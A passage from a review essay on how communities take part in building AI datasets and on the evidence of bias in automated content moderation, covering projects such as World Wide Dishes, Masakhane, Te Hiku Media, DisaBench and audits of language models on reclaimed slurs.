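5. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the descriptions into prompts, and the leader rated about 300 images that three image generators produced from them.

The organizations made real decisions about the content. The American organization emphasized family and celebration, while the two Kenyan organizations emphasized education. One dwarfism organization preferred the term "people of short stature" and the other "people with dwarfism", which suggests that a single global rule on respectful language would not have suited one of them.

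The categories also changed as the leaders met more people. At a workshop in Nairobi, 16 people with vision impairments worried that pictures of rural life would reinforce stereotypes. The leader then visited rural areas and met many visually impaired farmers. His organization had assumed that people with vision impairments did not farm. He added farming as a sub-theme. If he had consulted only the members who could easily get to the workshop, the library would have left these farmers out.

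Partnering with an organization doesn't settle who speaks for a community. The leader for short stature in Kenya consulted 57 people. The American leader consulted board members and committee chairs, and nobody from the organization's LGBTQ group took part. She liked being able to tell members that she, not Microsoft, had chosen the wording: "I got to decide on behalf of the dwarfism community". This is better than letting a company decide, but people with dwarfism outside the organization had no obvious way to object.

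Microsoft's software also limited their choices. It suggested five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 images, because a balanced dataset is easier to use for training and testing. The team did not enforce this strictly, and the American organization used only three themes. Thieme and colleagues admit that the structure still influenced how the organizations thought about representation.

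How the data will be used is less certain. Developers could use the leaders' ratings to train software that scores new images automatically, or to steer image generators towards pictures the communities prefer. The researchers have not shown that the libraries improve any model, and they say future work must find out how best to use them. A separate paper on governing the data was still in preparation.

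The reported contract terms are also lopsided. The organizations had to deliver their libraries and release them openly, but Thieme and colleagues mention no requirement that Microsoft improve a product. Open release may help other developers make better images, but it also makes it hard for an organization to act against a later use it dislikes, such as a company generating fake disabled customers for an advertisement.

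### The hidden work of go-betweens

The disability organizations already had members and meetings. A project without such a partner has to build its own network. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers of World Wide Dishes did this. World Wide Dishes is a dataset of photographs and descriptions of local food, which researchers can use to test whether image generators misrepresent that food. Four researchers had the idea in November 2023 and invited others, most of them from African countries, to lead the project with them. It grew to 12 organizers and 162 contributors and "community ambassadors", with some overlap between these roles.

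General appeals on social media brought in few dishes, so the ambassadors recruited friends and relatives one by one. When contributors could not understand the consent form that a university ethics board had approved, the ambassadors helped write a shorter one. They also ran WhatsApp discussion groups and regular office hours, where people could get help with the submission form. One ambassador noticed that the data had few dishes from Nigeria's Hausa community and found someone from that community to publicize the project.

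A finished entry shows almost none of this work. It may list a dish, its ingredients and the cutlery people eat it with, but some contributors had to phone their mothers and grandmothers because the internet had no reliable information about a dish they grew up with. Anyone who estimates the cost of community data by counting entries will miss most of the labour.

The contributors received no money. The organizers wanted to pay them but could not find a workable method because services such as PayPal and Wise were unavailable in many of the regions, and many people had no digital bank account. Some ambassadors became reluctant to ask friends and relatives to work for free. The feminicide project shows that international payment is possible, at least on a smaller scale. Its paid workshops had 45 places, but some payments still arrived late, and researchers had to advance money themselves.

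Publishing the data openly created more work. The organizers could release a photograph only if they knew that its owner allowed it, but many contributors had copied pictures from the internet. The ambassadors explained the rules repeatedly, but the organizers still had to delete images of uncertain origin. Hall and colleagues say the dataset was smaller and less representative as a result.

The organizers and ambassadors had considerable power over the form and recruitment. Contributors could suggest changes through them, and the organizers switched from their planned mailing lists to WhatsApp because people asked for it. No contributor could control what happened in the end. Hall and colleagues say communities face a catch-22, because they must either do the work of describing their culture or let AI models leave it out. Even those who do the work have no guarantee that a company will use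 the data to build a better model.

### Who controls language data

Masakhane, a network of volunteers and researchers who build language technology for African languages, gives its members more influence over the agenda. It began with machine translation. *Beyond English-Centric AI* (Radiya-Dixit and Bogen, 2024), a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, describes how a person may join as a translator, receive training and later help to build models. Masakhane shares its agendas and meeting notes openly, and participants can vote on the agenda. Unlike the annotators in XTREMESPEECH or ModelCitizens, a translator who thinks the group is working on the wrong problem can therefore say so and may win the vote.

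Setting the agenda does not give a community control over the data. Masakhane is open source, which helps students and small companies that could never afford to collect the data themselves, but also helps large companies. A related group, HausaNLP, collaborated with the AI company Cohere, which used one of the group's datasets to build a multilingual model called Aya. However, an open licence doesn't require companies to collaborate with the communities whose data they use.

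Ye and colleagues released REACT under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit the source and publish any adapted version under the same terms. The licence doesn't forbid harmful uses, and the publisher can't withdraw it from anyone who follows its terms. For example, it would let a government censor use the 254 Russian sentences in REACT that are positive about LGBTQ people to train a system that finds supportive posts.

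Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, took a more restrictive approach. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and in ten days collected about 300 hours of labelled speech, which it used to build speech recognition software. Its Kaitiakitanga Licence is named after the Māori word for guardianship. Under this principle, Te Hiku Media looks after the recordings but does not own them, outsiders need its permission to use them, and any benefits should go back to the Māori people.

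Such a licence protects a dataset only as far as the community can enforce it. As Hall and colleagues note, a community can restrict the use of a dataset only if it can show where the contents came from and that it has the right to license them. A court may enforce an agreement that a company signed to get access, but that agreement doesn't bind someone who obtains a leaked copy. It is also hard to prove that a company trained a model on particular recordings, and a small broadcaster may not be able to afford a lawsuit. No wording in a licence would protect the recordings as well as keeping them on the broadcaster's own servers and offering other people the finished software instead.

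The same choice arises with hate speech labels. If the federation of Argentine LGBTQIA+ groups published its examples of reclaimed slurs, any platform could use them to reduce wrongful removals. If it kept them private, it could demand a say in the moderation rules before granting access, but smaller platforms might not get the examples. The federation could also publish a few hundred sentences for testing and keep control of the larger training set.

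### How the projects compare

Contributors in all of these projects could stop contributing. The last column of the table concerns the power to end the whole project.

| Project | Who set the purpose? | Who wrote the categories? | Who received money? | Who controls the data? | Who could stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTREMESPEECH | Researchers | Researchers, with changes after discussion with fact-checkers | Fact-checkers, €1.50 per passage | Nobody in practice, since it is public | Researchers |
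| Feminicide workshops | Researchers, with an open discussion about possible tools | Researchers wrote a draft and participants revised it | Participants in the later stages | No formal rights for participants reported | Researchers, after discussion with participants |
| Community Library | Microsoft researchers | The organizations, within Microsoft's structure | The organizations, by contract | The contracts require open release | No right to stop reported |
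| World Wide Dishes | Four researchers, later joined by others | Organizers, with advice from ambassadors and contributors | Contributors received nothing | Nobody in practice, since it is public | Organizers |
| Masakhane | Members | Members, depending on the project | Depends on the project | Mostly open | Members can vote on the agenda |
| Te Hiku Media | The broadcaster | The broadcaster | Speakers donated their recordings | The broadcaster, as guardian | The broadcaster |

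Community members had the most influence over categories in the feminicide workshops and the Community Library, but researchers or a company had set the purpose of both. Masakhane's members can influence the purpose but give up most control over later use. Only Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization, kept control from beginning to end, which it could do because it ran the project and held the recordings.

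### Small scale, high cost and the evidence on quality

XTREMESPEECH is slightly larger than HateXplain, which ordinary crowdworkers labelled, so it is a counterexample to the frequent criticism that community data is too small to be useful. The other projects are much smaller. The 28 people who labelled news articles at home completed an average of 15.5 each, or about 430 in total, counting repeats separately. The Community Library aimed for 1,200 images, and some of its sub-themes ended up with few, including only seven images of visually impaired people in the digital economy.

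The amount of data needed depends on its use. A few hundred images cannot train an image generator from scratch, but Thieme and colleagues argue that small, high-quality datasets can help adjust or test an existing one. Small datasets are useful in moderation too. If a detector flags 60 of 200 harmless sentences that contain reclaimed slurs, its builders learn that it often mistakes these uses for harmful ones.

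The objection that community participation takes too much time and money is stronger, mainly because of the time. At the rates Gao and colleagues report, they paid participants less than $10,000 altogether. They estimate that a small team could have defined the task and outsourced it in about a week, whereas the workshops and labelling took ten months. In the Community Library, each leader worked about 39 days, including training and consultation, to produce 400 images, or roughly ten a day.

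Radiya-Dixit and Bogen suggest a cheaper method, in which a language model drafts the data and native speakers correct it. Ye and colleagues did this for a small part of REACT. The method probably saves the most time on subjects the model already handles well. It would have been much less useful for the Cameroonian dishes that contributors could find only by asking their families, or for the visually impaired farmers whom the Kenyan organization itself had overlooked.

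There is little evidence that community datasets are better than cheaper ones, which they would have to be for quality alone to justify their extra cost. The best evidence is specific errors that outsiders would probably have missed. Kenyan fact-checkers found a category that did not fit their country, and Spanish speakers objected to a phrase that excused murder. The leader for short stature in Kenya gave a bad rating to an AI-generated image of a teacher on a stool, partly because the stool lacked a second step and would be easy to fall off. Standard image-scoring software might have checked only that a stool was present.

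None of these projects compared its data with data that outsiders had made for the same purpose. Researchers could give a community organization and an ordinary research team equal budgets to build datasets of abusive and harmless posts, then train the same model on each dataset. Other members of the community could judge the models' decisions on new posts. If the ordinary team could afford ten times as many examples, its model might do better, even with more labeling mistakes. The community would still have a reason to want control over the data, but it could not argue that its control made the model more accurate.

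### What organizers can establish about their own projects

Most of what we know about these cases comes from the people who ran the projects. Their reports can show that a method is possible. Microsoft's researchers can document that three organizations assembled image libraries in three months, and anyone can check XTREMESPEECH for the label "large ethnic groups". Organizers are also credible when they report unflattering facts, such as late payments, deleted photographs or a missing Portuguese workshop.

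Organizers' accounts are less reliable about how much power other people had. An organizer who welcomes suggestions may sincerely believe that participants were equal partners, while a participant may have kept an objection private because the organizer was paying her. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have voiced negative feedback about pay. Of the 113 people who registered for their first workshop, 50 attended, and 28 people labelled articles at the end. Those who dropped out may have been busy or disappointed, and we cannot tell which from the enthusiasm of those who stayed.

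Sharing authorship with participants only partly reduces bias in accounts of a project. The Community Library paper has 17 authors, including three people from disability organizations, who could correct mistakes in the account. The other 14 had Microsoft affiliations, and an organization that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism of the first one. Radiya-Dixit and Bogen did not run Masakhane, but they relied on documents and on conversations with researchers in the field. Those researchers may see such groups differently from, say, a translator who left after a month.

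Projects that finish are also more likely to be reported. If a community stopped a project in its second week because it disliked the purpose, the organizers would have no dataset to write about, even though the participants had used the kind of power that participants in most projects lack. The published cases therefore cannot show how often such partnerships fail, or how often failure was the right result.

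Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Organizers could publish the first and last versions of their categories, the contract, and a list of the requests they refused. They could also pay an independent interviewer to talk to participants, including those who left. For World Wide Dishes, the researchers analysed notes and recordings supplied by nine of the organizers, and the contributors' experiences appear mostly as the ambassadors remembered them. Contributors who resented working unpaid might not have said so to an ambassador who was a friend.

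## What participants say about taking part

Participants in projects like these have described their experiences in a few workshops, surveys and annotation studies, but the researchers who questioned them had often organized the work.

### How people come to be asked

Reports on taking part can only include the experiences of people who were recruited. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 participatory AI projects and interviewed five people who had run such projects. Researchers or developers usually contacted participants first, most often through an organization such as a charity. Many papers left out the details of recruitment.

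All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. Writing to strangers worked less well, and one interviewee had a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a project. Another, who worked at a non-profit, said an unexpected offer of payment can look like market research, and that communities remember how a university has treated them. This interviewee still wrote to strangers, because relying on friends meant hearing from "the same people with the same interests". A third left out one affected group because ethics approval and other formalities might have added years to the study, and later regretted it.

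These explanations come from the recruiters. Kim, Balloli and colleagues interviewed no community groups, so the non-profits that ignored those emails may have had reasons the recruiters didn't know about.

### Queer in AI's workshops on bias bounties

In a bias bounty, a company invites the public to find biased or harmful outputs from its AI system and scores the entries by its own rules. Some members of Queer in AI, an organization of LGBTQIA+ researchers, took part in Twitter's bounty in 2021 and were disappointed that the scoring rules missed common harms to queer people. They then asked other people how such contests should work (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023, *Bound by the Bounty*). They held two three-hour sessions at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, one online and one in person. Nine teams of roughly three to five volunteers took part.

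Seven teams worried that AI systems misrepresent queer people, for example by forcing them into fixed categories. Six discussed the risks of taking part. One of these teams divided the risks into "privacy harm", such as being outed by a report about one's own experience, and "exposure harm" from having to look for abusive output. Another team asked, "Are bug bounties exploitative? People have to experience biases". Four teams discussed censorship. Participants described writing "le$bian" to get past filters, while disguised hate speech often went undetected.

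Dennler and colleagues conclude that communities should own the bounties, yet only two teams discussed ownership and incentives. This may be because of how the teams divided the work. The three online teams had all chosen to revise an existing scoring framework, and they criticised how companies run bounties. The six in-person teams started from the harms of a particular AI system, so they had less reason to ask who should run a contest. One online team wanted local youth centres to look after the data, with companies supplying only the tools. Another doubted that community ownership would be enough and asked whether it would reproduce the same power structures.

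The participants could afford to attend an academic conference and felt comfortable being seen at a queer event. The organizers, who also wrote the paper, had given them background reading on harms to queer people and on why queer communities distrust AI companies. The reading probably made them more likely to raise some criticisms.

### Disabled people's assessments of language models

In 2023 focus groups described in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), disabled people found the output of language models subtly offensive and reductive. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) asked 130 disabled people in the United States to rate up to ten comments each from a set of 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist (prejudiced against disabled people). On a ten-point scale, participants gave the ableist comments an average toxicity score of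 7.07, while three commercial toxicity detectors averaged 2.46. Several language models, however, exaggerated how ableist comments were, especially harmless ones.

Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations of why a comment was ableist. They liked the brevity but found the explanations generic, clinical and judgmental. They wanted an explanation to teach readers something about disabled people's lives.

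*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) compared GPT-4o's annotations with those of trained disabled annotators and reported a more favourable result. Disabled participants agreed with both equally. They valued the emotional depth of the human annotations but preferred GPT-4o's for their consistency and accessible style. The two studies' findings are compatible, since someone can find an explanation cold and still prefer it to one that is harder to follow. Neither study shows that disabled people want a model to decide which comments stay up.

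For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) at Microsoft gave disabled people more influence. More than 100 joined five one-hour online workshops about harmful answers from AI systems. In later working sessions, disabled contributors could veto any proposed category of harm they did not find meaningful, even if the team could measure it, but they had no veto over the AI systems themselves.

### Annotators who changed their task

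For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025), six annotators labelled posts about autism and explained what they found difficult. Four were neurodivergent, a term that covers autism, dyslexia and other differences in how people think. An autistic researcher led the study. The annotators first worked alone, then discussed the posts they disagreed on, and finally redesigned the labels together in an online session.

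The annotators wanted to know who was speaking. For example, one post told readers not to feel bad if they had never "handled" an autistic child, and the annotators could not tell whether the quotation marks were sarcastic. They also asked to change earlier labels as they learned more. One annotator first called a medical description of autistic children's responses as "atypical" implicitly ableist, but decided after a discussion that it was explicitly ableist. The annotators eventually dropped the distinction between explicit and implicit hostility, which the researchers had expected to matter, and asked only whether a post was anti-autistic. They welcomed a shared glossary that they could update.

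Agreement among annotators rose from worse than chance to moderate during the study. Rizvi attributes this partly to discussion, which helped annotators understand each other's reasoning. Discussion may also have made them conform, because they felt less confident about calling a post "not ableist" in front of others. Rizvi warns that if most annotators are not autistic, a majority vote will favour non-autistic people's views.

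*AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) describes a related dataset with several of the features these annotators wanted. The dataset shows the sentences around each target sentence, and its annotators could edit their glossary and revise their labels. The team still used the majority label in its analysis but also published the individual labels.

### The costs of taking part

Reading abuse repeatedly is a burden on annotators, even when their work produces better labels. Each of the nine AUTALIC annotators read 800 sentences, and the majority judged about one in ten sentences in the dataset to be ableist, so a typical annotator read around 80 ableist sentences. They received content warnings, worked at their own pace and could leave at any time. The annotators for *DisaBench* worked in sessions of no more than 60 to 90 minutes and could pass on categories that upset them. *ALTO*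 (2026) is a collection of online abuse of women in Africa and the Levant. Before its annotators, all of them women, started work, a content moderation researcher trained them to recognize trauma and look after themselves.

Payment varied widely. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) paid online workers to label potentially hateful posts and talk about their own experiences of marginalization. By comparison, *Directed Social Regard* (2026) recruited temporary staff with the help of a staffing agency, regardless of which communities they belonged to.

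| Task | Who did it | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling posts and describing personal experience (*Activating the Annotator*) | Online workers | 15–20 Canadian dollars an hour |
| Labelling potentially toxic text (*Directed Social Regard*) | Four temporary workers | 15 US dollars an hour |
| Labelling 800 sentences each (*AUTALIC*) | Nine student volunteers | Authorship and mentoring |
| Three-hour workshops (*Bound by the Bounty*) | Conference attendees | None; they volunteered |
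| One-hour interviews about recruitment (*RelAItionship Building*) | Five AI researchers | 50-dollar gift cards |

Researchers who talked about recruitment received the highest hourly rate in the table, more than anyone who read abuse. Hourly rates also leave out work that nobody counts as annotation. In *Come to us first* (2024), members of community organizations described cleaning data, explaining AI projects to local people and persuading them to trust a new tool. One had expected people to respond once the tool was available, but they did not. The mediators in World Wide Dishes did similar work.

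A third burden is having to speak for a whole group. Four people with experience of different disabilities labelled the answers in *DisaBench*. Two people labelled each answer, and they disagreed on 143 of 525. Each annotator tended to give the highest harm ratings to categories connected with their own disability. On whether an answer was pitying, agreement was 0.09, barely above chance. A blind annotator may know why a cooking tip is dangerous for her but have no special insight into what upsets a deaf person. A fifth person settled the disputes. The paper describes this person's expertise as finding flaws in AI systems and does not mention a disability.

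Participants can also reveal things they need to keep private. In *Activating the Annotator*, several workers disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The researchers limited the length of the conversation and did not press anyone who gave short answers about sensitive subjects. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of comments about gender on YouTube, did not require annotators to disclose personal experiences of abuse. When Chance and colleagues recruited people to judge reclaimed slurs, they promised that only the three project leaders would see the raw screening answers and that the team would delete those answers when the project ended.

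This protection makes it harder to publish each annotator's labels and group, as Goyal and colleagues did. In a pool of nine students who are also named as authors, a few such details could identify someone. Rizvi and colleagues therefore published the individual labels but not the annotators' individual identities. *DisaBench* withholds all its annotations.

Participants may also never learn what came of their input. Three of the five researchers interviewed by Kim, Balloli and colleagues said that non-profits were no longer using the software built for them. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the non-profit had changed how it collected data. Some partners still gained funding or better records. But an organization that vouched for a tool may find it harder to win people's trust again after the tool disappears. Anonymity can make the problem worse.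 Kim, Tanase and Mallon kept no record of who said what in their workshops, which protects participants but means they cannot trace a category of harm back to their own remarks.

### Who gains from inclusion

AI companies often justify these costs by promising that a community will benefit once a model represents it better. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, question that promise with an invented case. Thuy, a Vietnamese activist, labels photographs of cultural artefacts so that a company's image generator will depict them accurately. The company pays her once and gives her no rights over the data or the model. The paper then sets out who depends on whom:

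- The company depends on Thuy's community for knowledge that it cannot get by copying pictures from the internet.
- Community members who want to use the improved model depend on the company's prices, a reliable internet connection and an interface they can operate.
- Members who do not use it depend on other customers, such as advertisers and textbook publishers, to make pictures that do the community some good. Even accurate pictures may bring it neither money nor political power.
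- All members depend on the company to prevent impersonation and other misuse, although restrictions may reduce its profits.

The company is in a stronger position because it already has what it needs from Thuy, while most of her benefits depend on what other people do later. She could even lose work if a publisher that used to consult Vietnamese people generates its pictures instead.

The argument applies only partly to hate speech detectors. Prices matter less because a gay man in Buenos Aires can benefit from fewer wrongful removals without buying a detector. He still depends on a platform to adopt the better detector and set a sensible threshold.

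Thuy's case is speculative. Dalal and colleagues based it on their own experience as AI researchers, and two of them also worked on World Wide Dishes, so it is not independent confirmation of what happened there. They support including marginalized communities, and ask researchers to tell participants who will benefit and under what conditions. The appendix to *Provocation* adds that contributors have leverage because they can reduce, redirect or stop their contributions. Groups have more leverage than individuals, because a company can easily replace one annotator but not a federation that represents most of the local organizations.

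The main argument against staying out is that it leaves harmful errors in place. The detectors that underrated the severity of ableist comments affect disabled people whether or not they helped build them. In *DisaBench*, 13.9 per cent of ordinary questions led to harmful answers, and one model gave a blind person instructions for cooking an egg that involved touching a hot pan. Rizvi and colleagues found that a version of Meta's Llama model labelled 42 sentences as ableist that all their annotators considered harmless, and 29 of those came from discussions within the community.

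Labels from people who know the subject can improve a model. After training on part of AUTALIC, the language model BERT improved from 0.43 to 0.90 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It still produced many false alarms, and the same group of annotators labelled both the training and test sentences, so other autistic people might judge the model less favourably.

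This is a good argument for getting the knowledge into the system, but it does not justify one-off payments or a lack of control. A company could collect the same labels while paying fair wages, giving participants a veto and reporting back to them. The veto in *DisaBench* shows that a large company can do at least some of this.

### Refusal and the people nobody interviewed

Ajmani and colleagues describe "reluctant data contributors", people who would withdraw their data from AI training but never get the chance. One interviewee volunteered for an online community and knew that companies used its data, but did not want them to. Another realized that her public research blogs had become training data.

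Researchers who collect photographs from blind people have often asked for blanket consent at the start and then decided which pictures were safe to publish. *AccessShare* (2024) describes work with ten blind people on ways to give them more control, and reports that having alternatives to choose from shaped their decisions about sharing. Someone who refuses on a yes-or-no form might therefore have shared a few pictures if offered other options.

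Some objections concern the system itself, and paying participants would not resolve them. One team at the Queer in AI workshops said that the right advice to a developer is often "you should not be doing this", which a contest for finding flaws cannot reward. Another team pointed out that greater visibility can bring harassment, so some queer people may not want a system to recognize them better.

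How often people refuse to take part is unknown. Kim, Balloli and colleagues found that researchers tended to write up the approaches that worked, though they also had stories about approaches that failed. One interviewee said that academic and non-profit settings can feel almost violent to some people, who are unlikely to attend a workshop and explain why.

The available evidence comes mostly from people who agreed to take part, in groups as small as six annotators or nine teams. The largest group, the 170 disabled people in the study by Phutane and colleagues, answered questions about AI, not about what taking part was like. Many participants also had reasons to be polite. The AUTALIC annotators were students the research team was mentoring, and the *DisaBench* workshops recruited through a disability employee network, whose members may hesitate to criticize their employer's products. Someone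 who feared being outed would probably have avoided the Queer in AI workshops, so the six teams that raised such risks may understate how much those risks matter.

Researchers could easily fill part of this gap by publishing how many people they approached, how many declined or never answered, and how many left early. Readers could then tell whether a project with two participating organizations had approached 60 or only those two.

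## What is known about automated moderation in use

Moderation software trained on labelled posts is also used on people who had no part in the labelling, including those who refused to take part. Researchers have tested this software from outside, users have reported what platforms removed, and companies have published error rates. Each kind of evidence has gaps, so it matters which kind a claim about bias relies on.

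### Dialect and posts about racism

Early concern about bias centred on dialect. Public Knowledge, a US group that campaigns on technology policy, cites a study in which Black people were one and a half times as likely as white people to have content flagged on Twitter. Posts in African American Vernacular English were more than twice as likely as usual to be flagged. This can happen even without a rule about race if annotators who don't know the dialect mark its everyday phrases as rude.

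Moderation can censor a post in standard English because of its subject. In *Won't you be my neighbor?*, Lee (2023) used millions of posts from neighbourhood-based social media to compare posts about racial discrimination where the writers live with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Comparing two kinds of complaint helps separate the effect of the subject from that of anger, since complaints of any kind tend to be angry. For example, someone whose neighbour called the police over loud music may write as bitterly as someone whose neighbour called them on a Black man unlocking his own front door, but only the second post mentions race. Lee found that both algorithms and people censored posts about discrimination more heavily than other negative posts.

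Lee and colleagues later ran real posts through five widely used moderation algorithms, including the latest large language models at the time. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts describing racism as toxic, and human users disproportionately flagged them for removal. In a follow-up experiment, just seeing other people's posts suppressed in this way gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and of their own place in it.

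If a neighbourhood site replaced its moderation software with reports from residents, accounts of racism would still be flagged more often than other complaints. Software and users may also reinforce each other's tendency to flag these accounts when users' judgments become training labels. But the people who flagged these posts were ordinary users of the site, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a panel of Black residents would have judged the same posts. Advice to put a human in charge is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people should decide.

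Lee and colleagues also tried reframing the guidelines for users, which led people across the political spectrum to silence these posts less often. This is encouraging because a platform can reword its guidelines at almost no expense. But the platform still controls the wording, and the evidence comes from one kind of site, where neighbours may know each other.

### What users say platforms remove

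Chance and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Black, trans and gender-queer users face disproportionate removals, inconsistent enforcement and shadow banning, in which a platform makes posts harder to find without telling the author. In one survey, Black, transgender and politically conservative users all reported high rates of removed posts and accounts, but the type of content removed differed between the groups.

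| Group | Content they were more likely to lose |
|---|---|
| Conservative users | Posts that were offensive, adult, misinformation or hate speech, or allegedly so |
| Transgender users | Posts wrongly classed as adult, posts criticizing a dominant group, and posts about being trans or queer |
| Black users | Posts about racism or racial justice |

Much of what the conservatives lost seems to have been content that the rules were meant to catch, whereas the transgender and Black users often lost posts about their own lives. A platform that only counted removals per group would miss this difference. A review of research by Tech Policy Press similarly concludes that when platforms treat content unequally, they overwhelmingly disadvantage marginalized groups, including people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities and women. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights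 group, lists the repeated misclassification of LGBTQ+ content as adult among the known failures of automated moderation.

For disabled people, the clearest evidence is Phutane and colleagues' finding that commercial detectors underrate ableist abuse.

Surveys are limited because people judge for themselves whether they broke the rules, may never notice a shadow ban, and usually can't tell whether software or a moderator removed a post. But surveys can ask about posts that people decided not to write, which are missing from samples of removed posts and from platforms' error rates. Some Black users, for example, don't share their experiences of racism on social media because they expect harassment or disbelief.

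### Language models and reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is an outside audit that gave nine systems the same 300 posts and compared the results. The posts came from the earlier study of reclaimed slurs, with 100 for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word for gay men, and the b-word for women. The systems were four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective API, which represented the older technology. Members of the relevant communities had already judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory, assuming that the post's author belonged to the group.

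The results were poor. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and the moderation tool, both from OpenAI, did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Across all three slurs, agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. Dedicated moderation tools had also done poorly on ModelCitizens.

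Systems built for moderation had no consistent advantage over general-purpose ones. WildGuard, a moderation system, flagged every post that used reclaimed language as harmful. It was designed mainly to screen conversations between people and chatbots, so the test did not fully match its intended use, but a platform that used it on ordinary posts would get the same result.

Nearly every system did worst on the n-word, and Chance and Chang point out that this burden falls on Black users. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the annotators also disagreed most about that word. Agreement among them was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Low agreement within a community limits how closely a model can agree with it. But this should push a model's score towards zero, and most scores for the n-word were below zero, so the annotators' disagreement is probably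 not the whole explanation.

Chance and Chang then tested whether adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt would help. This matters to anyone who hopes communities can correct a language model by writing down their own rules. The definitions improved the results for GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation tool and Google's Gemma 2, but with Meta's Llama 3, the changes were wrong more often than right. The models' explanations also changed, sometimes more than their decisions. Words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride", replaced more specific remarks about how each community uses its word.

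The largest improvement came from ShieldGemma, a Google system that estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy. The researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average estimate fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. If a platform removed posts at a threshold of 0.5, a friendly post that dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 would now stay up, but so would an insult that dropped from 0.55 to 0.49. The new sentence mostly made the system more lenient, much as raising the threshold would have, and the researchers found no improvement in its ability to tell the two uses apart.

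The researchers could not change the policy through the prompt in two of the other systems, WildGuard and Meta's LlamaGuard 3. A community that found a fault in either would depend on the developer to fix it or on the platform to switch products. This supports part of Neumann and colleagues' doubt about prompts as a form of control.

The audit has two limits. Some of the systems report only whether a post is harmful, so the researchers had to treat every such flag as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, even though a post can use a slur in a friendly way and break a rule in some other way. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are also old by late-2026 standards, so newer models may do better.

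Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the Annenberg School for Communication ran 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems, including Perspective API, GPT-4o and the moderation tools of OpenAI and Mistral. The systems often disagreed, and they disagreed more about some demographic groups than others. Two platforms with identical rules against hate speech could therefore protect the same group unequally because they use different software.

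Fasching thinks it highly likely that large platforms use these systems or similar ones, or are seriously considering them, but the platforms do not make clear which models they run. Audits like these can therefore reveal a fault in a product, but not how many people on Instagram it harms.

### Unequal enforcement across languages

Platforms also enforce their rules less reliably in some languages than in others. The Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026) collects eight articles on the regions where most of the world's internet users live. Gamage and colleagues document that platforms left deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people) in South Asian languages online after users reported them, but removed equivalents in English. Mustafa and Wu found systematic gaps in the tests developers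 use to check the safety of AI systems in languages with little training data. A developer could therefore report good safety results while knowing very little about how its model handles these languages.

In the same issue, Chala analysed 147 decisions of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals, and found that English-language cases had structural advantages in how the Board routed them. According to the article's title, language shapes "procedure, not outcome", so the study does not show that the Board rules against speakers of other languages. It also covers only cases that reached the Board, and most disputes never do.

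Both kinds of error have affected Arabic speakers. According to EFF, documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that Meta's terrorism detectors wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time, and that its systems often missed hate speech. The figure presumably means that 77 per cent of the deletions were mistakes, not that Meta deleted 77 per cent of all nonviolent Arabic posts. EFF links current failures to labelling, citing research on datasets in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili whose labels contain errors and bias, partly because dataset builders hired few annotators who speak those languages.

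Human moderation has also failed speakers of smaller languages. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, describes the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its role found that Facebook had only two people reviewing content in Sinhala, the language organizers used to mobilize attacks. Careful review by a fluent moderator was mostly unavailable to Muslims in Sri Lanka at the time, and an imperfect detector might have been an improvement.

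### The practical case for automation

Volume is the most obvious reason to automate. Meta counts the posts and other items on Facebook and Instagram in hundreds of billions per quarter. If the total were a cautious 100 billion and a person needed ten seconds to check each item, Meta would need about 380,000 people working eight hours a day, every day of the quarter, with no extra time for difficult cases or appeals. No platform needs to check everything by hand, but some form of automatic sorting is unavoidable at this size.

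Software is also fast, which matters when a threat or a private image is spreading, and it can spare people from looking at disturbing material. EFF, which is critical of automation, considers sparing people its main benefit, because moderation work often pays little and devastates moderators' mental health. EFF adds that people who train the models face similar material. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, notes that many of the workers who helped train moderation models, often suffering personally as a result, now look set to lose their jobs to those models.

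Language models can give users a reason for a decision, and they may work in languages for which a platform never hired enough staff. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, up from about 80 languages. It also said they can adapt to slang, emoji, code words and the culture of small communities. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams while making over 60 per cent fewer mistakes, and they found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

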